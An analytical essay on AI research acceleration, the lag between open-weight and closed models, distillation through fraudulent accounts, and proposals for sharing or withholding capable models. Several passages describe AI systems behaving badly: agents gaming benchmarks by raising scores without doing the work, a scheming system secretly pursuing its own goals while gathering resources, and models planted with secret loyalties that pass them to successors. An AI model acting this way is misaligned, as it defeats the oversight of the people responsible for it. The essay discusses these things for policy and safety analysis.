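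People who have the weights can also retrain the model. One task in *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is to make the open-weight model GLM-4.7-Flash a better coding agent by having it practise on 655 programming tasks. The budget is 12 hours on four Nvidia GB300 chips, which many university groups could afford. Someone could use similar methods to make a model better at AI research. *MLExpert* (2026) aims to produce a model for machine-learning engineering, and *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) concerns post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Customers with hosted access can retrain a model only if its developer offers this, and only under the developer's rules.

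Developers have to apply any controls before they publish a model's weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Z.ai's concern was hacking, but a developer could also use such a delay to test how much its model helps with AI research.

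### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index, found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better, and counted the days since then.

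The scores have margins of error, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with an earlier model if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples. This test is lenient, and the average lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright.

Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The difference is small compared with the margins of error, so Kimi K2.6 could count as matching Gemini 3 Pro under the lenient test but not the strict one.

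Epoch also measured the gap in points. It averaged 8 (90 percent interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag is probably longer than four months. Epoch's two reasons are that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, and that closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, measures how long an open model took to match each score a closed model had already reached. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

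The likely explanation is that developers of open models train on public benchmark questions, deliberately or by accident, more than other developers do. But the private figure could also be too high. To keep their questions secret, some evaluators run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and faults in the hosting can lower a model's score.

CAISI hosts the models itself, and its results fall between these extremes. In the spring, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It later judged GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

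The lag also depends on the subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate of 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity. UK AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months on its own cybersecurity tests, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a general index instead and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, though Claude Fable 5 was already 9 points ahead of both.

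These sources also disagree about the trend. Epoch's average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so by that measure the lag has grown slightly. The LessWrong analysis also shows growth, starting from a low point in January 2025. But AISI's figures for cybersecurity show the lag shrinking, and Mozilla reported in September that the general lag had narrowed to just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware.

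The longer estimates are probably a better guide for AI research. A company's own training code and unpublished experiments are new to any outside model, so they resemble a private benchmark more than a public one.

### How well open models do AI research

There is no good measurement of how much the leading open-weight models speed up AI research. The closest substitutes are benchmarks that give an AI agent a few hours to complete a well-defined AI development task, along with programming tests.

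Singularity-Bench is one of the broadest benchmarks. Its six tasks include training a language model from scratch, building software to run a model with 320 billion parameters, and managing 16 chips that serve 28 different models. Agents get 4 to 12 hours, 1 to 16 chips, very basic starting code and no internet access. Zhou and colleagues compare the results with established human-made software and training recipes on the same hardware.

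Claude Opus 5.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, matched or beat the human work on all six tasks and scored 1.25 on the combined index. The other ten agents averaged 0.60. The best agent with an open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash running in OpenAI's Codex, scored below all three agents with closed models, so the open-weight agents must have averaged less than 0.60. The DeepSeek agent was also the cheapest to run, at $4.36 in model fees, so its users could afford many more attempts.

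Zhou and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 may have the skills to reach "the singularity", by which they mean agents taking full charge of AI development. Their tasks do not test this, because people chose the goals and the scoring method. But the gap between Opus 5.5 and the open-weight agents is large even on work with clear goals.

A smaller test points the other way. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* describes a benchmark that gives an agent one H100 chip and 10 hours to improve a small language model by any method. The score averages results for four such models on seven tests. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports scores of 34.3 percent for GLM-5.2, 34.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 30.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.

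These results don't show that GLM-5.2 is as good at AI research as the two Claude models. Fable 5 is generally stronger than Opus 4.8, so its lower score suggests either that the benchmark is a poor guide to overall ability or that Fable 5's safeguard on AI development interfered. Agents can also cheat on such tests by raising the score without doing the work. PostTrainBench v1.1, from July 2026, was meant to make this harder.

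CAISI's programming tests show how much the choice of benchmark matters. SWE-bench Verified uses public problems from well-known software projects. In PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Weights | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 73.6 | 43.8 |
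| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 89.6 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public test and 36 on the private one. Z.ai places GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. An AI company choosing a model for its own engineering work would learn more from the private test.

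GLM-5.3 seems to have closed part of this gap. MindStudio, a software company, reports that the model scored 66.9 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, up from 46.2 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 scored 67.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7.

Some of the software that turns a model into a research agent is public too. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch lets an agent change a model's design and training method within a single training script. Such software can make up for a weaker model. Wizwand's *General Reasoning Average on PostTrainBench* lists GLM-4.7, from December 2025, at 20 percent with basic agent software and 31.9 percent with a method called ANDES. Its best listed result for Claude Opus 4.6, a newer closed model, is 28.5 percent. The ANDES figure comes from the method's own developers. All these scores are far below the 44.8 percent average for the official versions of the small models the agents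 trained, which were produced by the companies that made those models.

### What the lag means for a policy of withholding

Suppose a closed developer refuses to share a model that speeds up AI research. If open-weight models stay four months behind, other developers will have an equivalent about four months later. If the private benchmarks are right, the delay will be 8 to 10 months. The original developer will probably have a better model by then, so the others keep speeding up but stay behind.

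When models improve this quickly, it matters whether open-weight models lag closed ones by two months or eight. In October 2026, an open-weight model eight months behind would have been roughly level with the closed models of February, when Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research and development. A model two months behind would have been comparable to the closed models of August, when Claude led 26 percent. The comparison is rough because Anthropic also had unreleased models to work with.

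The calculation also assumes that closed developers release their best models. Suppose a company finishes a model in July, uses it for research, and releases it in September. If an open-weight equivalent appears four months after the release, the company has had six months of exclusive use. If the company never releases the model, Epoch's method leaves it out. The measured lag could then stay at four months while the actual lag grew.

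Partial limits lose their effect in a similar way. In June, Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. On FrontierSWE, another coding benchmark, MindStudio lists scores of 66.5 for Opus 4.8 and 88.2 for Fable 5. GLM-5.3, which came out within about three months of Fable 5, scored 78.1. A competitor that Anthropic had switched to Opus 4.8 could therefore have recovered about half of the difference by using GLM-5.3. FrontierSWE tests programming, so these scores provide little evidence about help with research ideas.

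Whether withholding a model also lengthens the lag depends on how open-weight developers make progress. If they rely on their own research, withholding it doesn't change when they will match it, unless they would have used it to speed up that research. If they train on the outputs of closed models, withholding it lengthens the lag because they can't get its outputs.

### Distillation as sharing the developer did not choose

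In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax generated over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, about 150,000, or around 1 percent.

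Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, payment methods and other technical traces. It says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. Some other AI companies had noticed the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could compare the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans.

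These claims are fairly credible because they are specific and Anthropic would be embarrassed if they were wrong. But Anthropic published none of the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the claims. It also competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the findings to argue for controls on chip exports to China. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that American companies' warnings about powerful AI reflect both real safety concerns and "commercial anxiety".

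Anthropic's broader claim, that these companies' progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, is less well supported. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a company's model learned from them. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with Claude's outputs and one without, and compare them.

The case does show that hosted access is hard to withdraw from a determined user. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Individual requests often looked harmless, and only their repetition across many accounts revealed that they were for distillation.

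### How much research ability can pass through outputs

A model trained on another model's outputs can learn only what those outputs contain. They contain a lot of programming and tool use, which Anthropic says all three companies targeted and which make up much of the engineering in AI research. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against scoring guides. Such grades are useful for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts. So distillation can pass on some of a model's judgement about what counts as good work, as well as examples of that work.

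The ability to choose and pursue a promising research idea is probably harder to copy, partly because the models available to outsiders in mid-2026 had little of it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did the engineering well but gave up on ambitious ideas within hours, so training on records of their work would mostly teach engineering. This could change as models get better at research, because a full record of an agent's work would then include good decisions about what to try next.

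Kimi K3's results on hacking tests may point to another limit. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the most capable closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain the difference.

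One possible reason is that closed models refuse many requests for such attacks, so their outputs contain few examples to learn from. If so, limiting a hosted model's help with AI development would also make that help harder to distil. But a developer may still reach research abilities that it could not copy, just as GLM-5.3's hacking ability improved as Z.ai did more post-training. Z.ai describes that improvement as emergent, meaning that it was not a specific target.

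Distillation also takes time and requires access to the model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It could not have done this with a model that Anthropic used only internally, so internal deployment protects against distillation much better than hosted access does.

A thief who stole a model's weights would get everything that distillation misses, including any abilities the developer limits for customers. At one byte per parameter, a model with 320 billion parameters takes up about 320 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The thief would still need chips to run it; Singularity-Bench provides four GB300s for a model of that size. An unreleased model is an especially valuable target because nobody outside the company has anything comparable. A developer that relies on exclusive access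 therefore has more to lose from poor security, and it may not find out that someone else has a copy.

### Whether recipients have enough chips to matter

One argument for worrying less about open release is that most people who download a model have few chips. As the worked example showed, extra research labour achieves little if experiment compute is the bottleneck. Running the model also uses chips that the recipient could have used for experiments.

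This argument is convincing for large training runs but less so for other parts of AI development. Singularity-Bench includes work on faster serving software and better tools for agents, and no task needs more than 16 chips. ANDES raised the score of an existing model without a new frontier training run. Thousands of small groups could work on such problems, and each improvement they publish is available to everyone. The number of these groups should grow, since Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within about a year.

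It is unclear how much these discoveries would add. Some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and small groups lack the compute to test for this. Groups using the same model may also try many of the same ideas. Frontier developers may have already found the best ones and kept them secret, in which case publication would help other followers catch up without making the leader faster.

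The strongest reason to doubt the argument about chips is that open-weight developers can use each other's models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have far more computing power than a university group, though less than the leading American companies. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train V4 Pro, roughly a seventh of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5. If a competitor published a model that was good at AI research, each of these companies could use it to speed up its own work without paying or asking permission.

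Open release therefore probably does more to spread acceleration than to speed up the frontier. The leading closed developers already have better models for their own research, so they gain little from a published one except the discoveries others make with it. The exception, as in the worked example, is a follower that is behind on models but ahead on chips.

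## The proposal to share capabilities so that no small group holds them alone

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't keep the model to itself, but it also gives up any say in who uses it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, proposes more limited sharing. The developer of a very capable model would give several independent parties access to it, so that they and the developer could keep one another in check. The aim is to prevent a coup in which a few people use AI to seize control of a country, possibly an established democracy.

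The argument concerns AI systems far more capable than those of April 2025, when the report came out. These systems would outperform the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

### How a few people could end up with the best models

Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and many of them may refuse. AI systems that could replace these people would remove that check. The systems might openly obey one leader. They might have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI systems that are very good at what a coup requires. Automated AI research makes secret loyalties and exclusive access more likely.

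Forethought expects fewer developers to remain at the frontier, because training costs are rising and a government might merge several developers into one project for security reasons. Automated research could then widen the gap between those that remain, because the first developer whose AI systems outperform human experts at research would improve its algorithms much faster than its competitors. It could extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors, or even sabotaging them.

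Outsiders would fall behind too. Developers already use models internally for months before releasing them, and that delay matters far more when progress is fast. Developers would probably never release some capabilities, such as advanced weapons research, because they are too dangerous.

Access could also narrow inside the company. Many employees can use the best models today because they need them for their work. If AI systems took over the research, the company could shut most of them out and leave a few executives in charge of a huge AI workforce. A chief executive could demand a version without safeguards or monitoring on the grounds that it would save time, and a head of state could demand one on grounds of national security.

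The people with access could then use it to hack military systems, design weapons or plan a political takeover. A chief executive could also order the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. That generation could do the same to its successors, and an army could eventually buy some of these secretly loyal systems. In 2025, planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model would have taken a lot of technical work, and someone would probably have noticed. With automated research, the chief executive might not need any human help.

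Even if several companies had equally good models, the executives of one could still deny their own staff access to its model. Sharing that model with a competitor would do little to prevent this, and giving more people inside the company access would not reduce any lead it had over other companies.

### What Forethought would share, and with whom

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend different recipients for different capabilities.

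| Capability | Who should have it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Employees on several teams, auditors, and evaluation bodies such as AI safety institutes | Nobody should be able to create secret loyalties that others cannot detect |
| Hacking | At first, only those who secure critical systems; later, more people | Defenders need time to fix flaws |
| Strategy and general intellectual work | The public where possible; otherwise many parties, including all political parties and foreign governments | Wide access is mostly beneficial, and no one should be able to outplan everyone else |
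| Military research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing the work | The capability is dangerous in itself |

For hacking, Anthropic has since followed roughly this order with Project Glasswing, which gave defenders early access to a Claude model.

For AI research, the recommendation is also that no single team or small group of executives should have much stronger AI research capabilities than anyone else, whether through better models or more computing power. Computing power matters because an auditor with the same model as the company but a thousandth of its chips could check far less of its work.

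The passage is about teams, executives and the people who oversee them. Its list does not name competing developers, and "anyone else" would include them only if taken literally.

The proposal's stated purpose is to detect tampering. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty may need to search the model's training data, code and internal workings. If the company's AI systems are much better than the auditor's, they may be able to hide things from the auditor. Sharing AI research ability for this purpose would do little to spread the acceleration of AI development, because an auditor who inspects training code is not building a competing model.

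However, if an auditor relies on the company's own model, that model may share the loyalty the auditor is looking for. Forethought raises this problem about audits by a single dominant project, and it seems to apply equally to an outside auditor using that project's model. A model from another developer would be safer, but only if it were good enough. Auditors therefore have a reason to want several developers at a similar level, though the recommendations do not ask the leader to help its competitors catch up. Elsewhere, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar oppose merging developers unless other risks make it necessary, partly because AI systems from different developers could monitor each other.

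### The safeguards on AI research help

Models should refuse to help anyone get around the company's security or plant a secret loyalty. This rule is hard to apply because researchers studying how to detect secret loyalties have to train models that have them. Their requests may look the same as those of someone making a real attempt.

Forethought suggests two ways to deal with this. The company could allow such work by default, log it, and later check whether it fits the user's official duties. Or the model could refuse until several people have approved the work. Projects that use a lot of computing power should need more approvals and closer review, because these projects are more likely to produce a loyalty that others cannot detect, or a powerful model with no safeguards.

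Both methods depend on reviewers whom the chief executive cannot overrule or dismiss. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards. They hope that most people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they happened to have an easy chance. This hope is reasonable, but the safeguards offer less protection against someone who has planned a coup for years.

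Another option is to withhold a dangerous capability from everyone, but this is safe only if the safeguards work. If one person gets around them, that person alone has the capability.

### Internal deployment that outsiders cannot see

Executives could also build up power without anyone outside the company knowing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explains why a company might keep its best systems to itself. AI researchers are its scarcest and most valuable workers, so a system that can do their jobs may be worth more used internally than sold. The leading company gains most from using such systems and can extend its lead. It may then release less to protect that lead, and might never release some systems at all.

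Governments and the public learn much of what they know about AI from products they can test. If a company's progress sped up while its products stayed the same, it could gain economic and political power before a government saw any reason to respond. Stix and colleagues warn that this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

They also consider the danger that the executives themselves are deceived. A scheming AI system, one that secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend, could do a company's research while gathering resources for its own purposes. Sharing control among more executives would not help if none of them knew what the system was doing.

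Apollo mostly recommends giving more people information. Before using a highly advanced system internally, a company would tell selected staff and government agencies about the system's capabilities, test results and safety measures. A dedicated team and a board would oversee its use. The company would also prepare emergency plans with governments and test its systems for scheming.

Another recommendation is to give staff access based on need, possibly with security clearances. This could conflict with Forethought's proposal, because having fewer users reduces the opportunities for theft and misuse but also means fewer people know first-hand what the system can do. A company could reduce the conflict by letting only a few people run the system and many more read the records of its use.

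Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that little was known about internal deployment. METR later found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the company's acceleration. This supports the claim that outsiders can miss a large change inside a company, but it is not evidence that anyone there was gathering power improperly.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, requires the company to publish a discussion of certain internal models within 30 days of deciding that they pose significant extra risks. These include any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for signs of trouble, including suspicious behaviour by insiders. It recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, every frontier developer should stop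 staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around its internal rules. But Anthropic does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

### Whether exclusive access is worse for AI research than for other capabilities

A group with sole access to an excellent hacking model can do great damage, but its advantage tends to shrink as software owners fix the flaws it exploits. An advantage in AI research can instead grow with use if *r* is above 1.

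AI research is also easier to hide than hacking or weapons development. Hackers have to enter other people's computers, where they may leave traces, and weapons need factories and tests. A developer does its research on its own chips, which it would be running anyway, and can hold back the resulting model for as long as it likes.

Finally, a developer can turn AI research ability into other capabilities. A company best at AI research can train a model for hacking or persuasion, whereas a model good only at persuasion would be little help in building a hacking model. The company can also influence the loyalties of future AI systems that other institutions will depend on. Turning research ability into weapons is harder, since someone still has to manufacture them, although Forethought imagines robots eventually doing this too.

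These conversions take time, which makes exclusive access to AI research a less urgent danger in one respect. A group with a sufficiently powerful hacking model could attack an army's computers this week. A group with a research model would first have to build the hacking model, which would give others time to intervene if they knew about it. Exclusive access to hacking is therefore probably more dangerous over a few weeks, but exclusive access to AI research is probably worse over a year or more if the lead keeps growing and nobody outside can see it.

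### What could stop a lead from turning into control

Diminishing returns or a shortage of compute for experiments could stop the lead from growing, but the estimates discussed earlier are too uncertain for anyone to count on either.

Competitors may also develop similar capabilities at about the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported large increases in their use of AI for research during 2026, so neither had this kind of capability to itself. Each may still have had models or methods that the other lacked.

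Leaks also spread capabilities. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, describes the movement of staff and interns between companies as an important way for ideas to spread. Automating research would weaken this effect, because fewer people would know how the newest systems work and the AI systems doing the research would not move to competitors. Leaks therefore protect against concentration better now than they would after a company had automated most of its research. Someone could still steal the model, but the thief might be worse than the company that built it.

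Employees are another obstacle as long as the company needs them. METR found that people still directed most of Anthropic's research in October 2026, so its executives could not yet have run all of it without them. The loss of this check might be gradual and hard to notice, since a company could automate one team's work at a time.

Governments could demand access, break up a company or take it over. They would have to know about the danger early enough, and Bostrom points out that openness about capabilities would help them see when and where to intervene. But taking over a company could just move its power to a few officials. Forethought lists heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and warns that a single government project could have a lead of many years and no commercial reason to share anything.

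### A race model in which smaller leads mean more risk

If the leader shares its AI system with competitors, all of them may become less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this could happen in a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

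A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works safely. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team builds a safe AI, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when *e* = 0 and considers losing as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can draw level by lowering its own safety to *s* − Δ. Winning this way would give it an expected payoff of *s* − Δ, because its AI would work safely only that often. Staying behind would give it *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore increase its precautions until the two payoffs are equal, which happens at:

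s = Δ / e

If the lead divided by *e* is more than 1, the leader chooses complete safety. With *e* at 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the safety level falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60 percent.

More teams also mean more risk, since the best two are then likely to be closer together. With μ and *e* both at 1, the average risk is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. Lowering *e* to 0.5 with two teams reduces it to 42 percent. The formula's inputs are made up, so these figures are useless as forecasts, but they show which changes lower the risk and which raise it.

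The model is a problem for transparency as well as sharing. In the case with two teams and *e* at 1, the risk falls from 67 to 50 percent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues find that this kind of ignorance is always safest. A developer that tells the public how far ahead it is also tells its competitors, who might respond by taking more risks. Confidential disclosure to auditors or governments would avoid much of this problem.

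Sharing can also reduce enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues mention sharing technologies and discoveries as a way to build trust. In the formula, sharing that halves the lead leaves the risk unchanged if it also halves enmity. A competitor that fears the winner will seize power has good reason to see losing as a disaster. A believable promise to share power or benefits might therefore greatly reduce enmity, but access to last year's model probably would not.

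The model leaves out the danger that worries Forethought, because if the winner's AI works as intended and the winner uses it to take over the country, this counts as a success in the model. Capabilities are also fixed from the start, so no team can use its lead to increase that lead. An auditor or a safety institute is not a team in the race, so giving it access leaves Δ unchanged unless the AI leaks. The objection is therefore much stronger against sharing with competitors than against what Forethought recommends.

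### Why a close competitor makes it harder to pause

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He thinks openness would make the final stage of AI development more closely competitive, because developers would differ mainly in their computing power and data. He mostly uses "openness" to mean publishing source code, algorithms and research as soon as possible, which is far broader than sharing a model with selected parties.

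A leader in a close race may be unable to stop for safety work. Bostrom imagines that making an AI system safe takes six months of extra work once everything else is finished. If a competitor is less than six months behind, the leader loses first place by doing the work. Safety measures that make a system slower can also lose the leader its place. Having many developers close to the frontier also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate precautions.

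In the worked example, a leader that had kept its model to itself for a year could pause for about 30 months before the follower caught up, but for less than six weeks if it had shared the model fully. Diminishing returns would shorten the longer pause, but the difference would still be large.

Bostrom accepts that openness makes it less likely that one developer will control the benefits of advanced AI, but he doubts that this holds in every case. If chips are plentiful and only one last idea is missing, publishing everything else would give many small groups a chance to find that idea, and one of them could then take control. He also doubts that having many AI systems would keep any one of them in check, since systems built from the same published code might share a flaw.

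He tentatively concludes that closer competition would probably increase existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. But he supports openness about safety techniques, and partial openness that lets outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. This is fairly close to what Forethought recommends for AI research, though Forethought starts from a different fear.

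### Anthropic's commitment to pause if it has a lead

Anthropic has written the connection between leads and pauses into its own rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the company had promised to pause if it could not put the required measures in place in time. This promise did not depend on what competitors did.

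Version 3.0 made the pause conditional. It applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. "Highly capable" currently means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If both conditions are met, Anthropic will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

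Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is the same reasoning as in Bostrom's example of a six-month delay.

Under a separate commitment, Anthropic will match its competitors' level of protection, delaying if necessary, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that its risks are contained. Neither commitment requires Anthropic to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, though it would still publish its assessment of the risks.

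Under these rules, it matters which competitor receives a model. Suppose Anthropic sold full AI research help to a company with poor safeguards, and the company used it to come close to building a highly capable model. Anthropic would lose its lead, and its commitment to pause would no longer apply. If the company had excellent safeguards and could prove it, the other commitment might take effect instead. A policy of sharing with all competitors, or with none, does not account for this difference.

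Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### A lead is useful only if the developer spends it on safety

The case for keeping a lead assumes that the leader will use the extra time to be careful. In the race model, the leader uses its whole lead for precautions, because it wants to avoid a disaster and has no other use for the time.

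A real company can also use a lead to release products sooner, win customers, impress investors or start on the next model. According to the head of Codex, for example, OpenAI used its head start with GPT-6 Astra to bring product plans forward, though it may also have spent time on safety.

Anthropic has tried to solve this problem by promising how it would use a lead. The promise is better than none, but it may never take effect. Competitors keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that none of them is close, and it could be a year ahead without knowing it. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a significant lead, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to conclude that it does not.

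It can also change the rules. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the revision, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author accepts that Anthropic nevertheless let people think it had bound itself to pause.

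Whether a lead makes the world safer therefore depends heavily on who has it. Helping competitors catch up could leave a careful developer too little time to make its systems safe, while a longer lead gives a reckless or power-seeking developer more time to act before anyone can stop it. Outsiders cannot reliably tell from public statements which kind of developer has the lead, and a company's leadership can change. Auditors with good enough access could check what a developer is doing with its lead without reducing that lead.

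## Access for selected recipients: companies, governments, evaluators and safety researchers

A developer can share a model with outsiders it chooses, without releasing it to everyone. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners that received the model for defensive security work, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

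### Why choosing recipients suited software flaws

By the time of the launch, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. Maintainers had fixed both before Anthropic described them.

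Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, so defenders who get the tool first can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. The fix also protects people who never had the model. A hospital that has never heard of Glasswing is safer once it installs the update. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long, but even a short head start helps, because each flaw that defenders fix in the meantime leaves fewer for later attackers to find.

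Anthropic has since widened access through an expanded verification programme, which it launched on 6 October. Security teams can apply for the programme's three levels, and Anthropic said Glasswing's members would move into one of them.

AI research has no equivalent of the repair. A developer that gets a research model early uses it to build a better model, and most of the benefit stays with that developer. The leader's rivals are best able to use such a model because they have plenty of chips and experienced researchers. In the worked example, a follower that was behind on models but ahead on chips overtook the leader about three months after getting full access.

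Choosing who gets a model does not determine what they do with it. Glasswing's partners included Google, a rival of Anthropic that develops frontier models. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general ability at coding and reasoning, which is also useful for writing training software. The announcement lists the security tasks that Anthropic expected partners to do but describes no technical barrier to other programming, though the contracts may have prohibited it.

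A closer parallel to Glasswing would be to give a research model to people whose results protect those without access. Safety researchers are the best candidates, because once they publish a method for making models less deceptive, any developer can use it.

### What Anthropic's automated alignment researchers did

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* examined whether models could speed up this work as they were already speeding up the development of their successors. In August, a larger study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten common failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

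Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip, and tried again after seeing the score. The agents could read each other's results but could not train the small model on a stronger model's outputs.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

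closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score. If a model starts at 0.4 and training raises it to 0.7, the method has closed half the gap to 1. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the model's score on just one benchmark.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. For each failure, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, which is good evidence that the agents had not just learned to pass particular tests. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

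The claim that the methods preserved the models' other abilities is weaker. The small models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed, because the check could not reliably detect a loss smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

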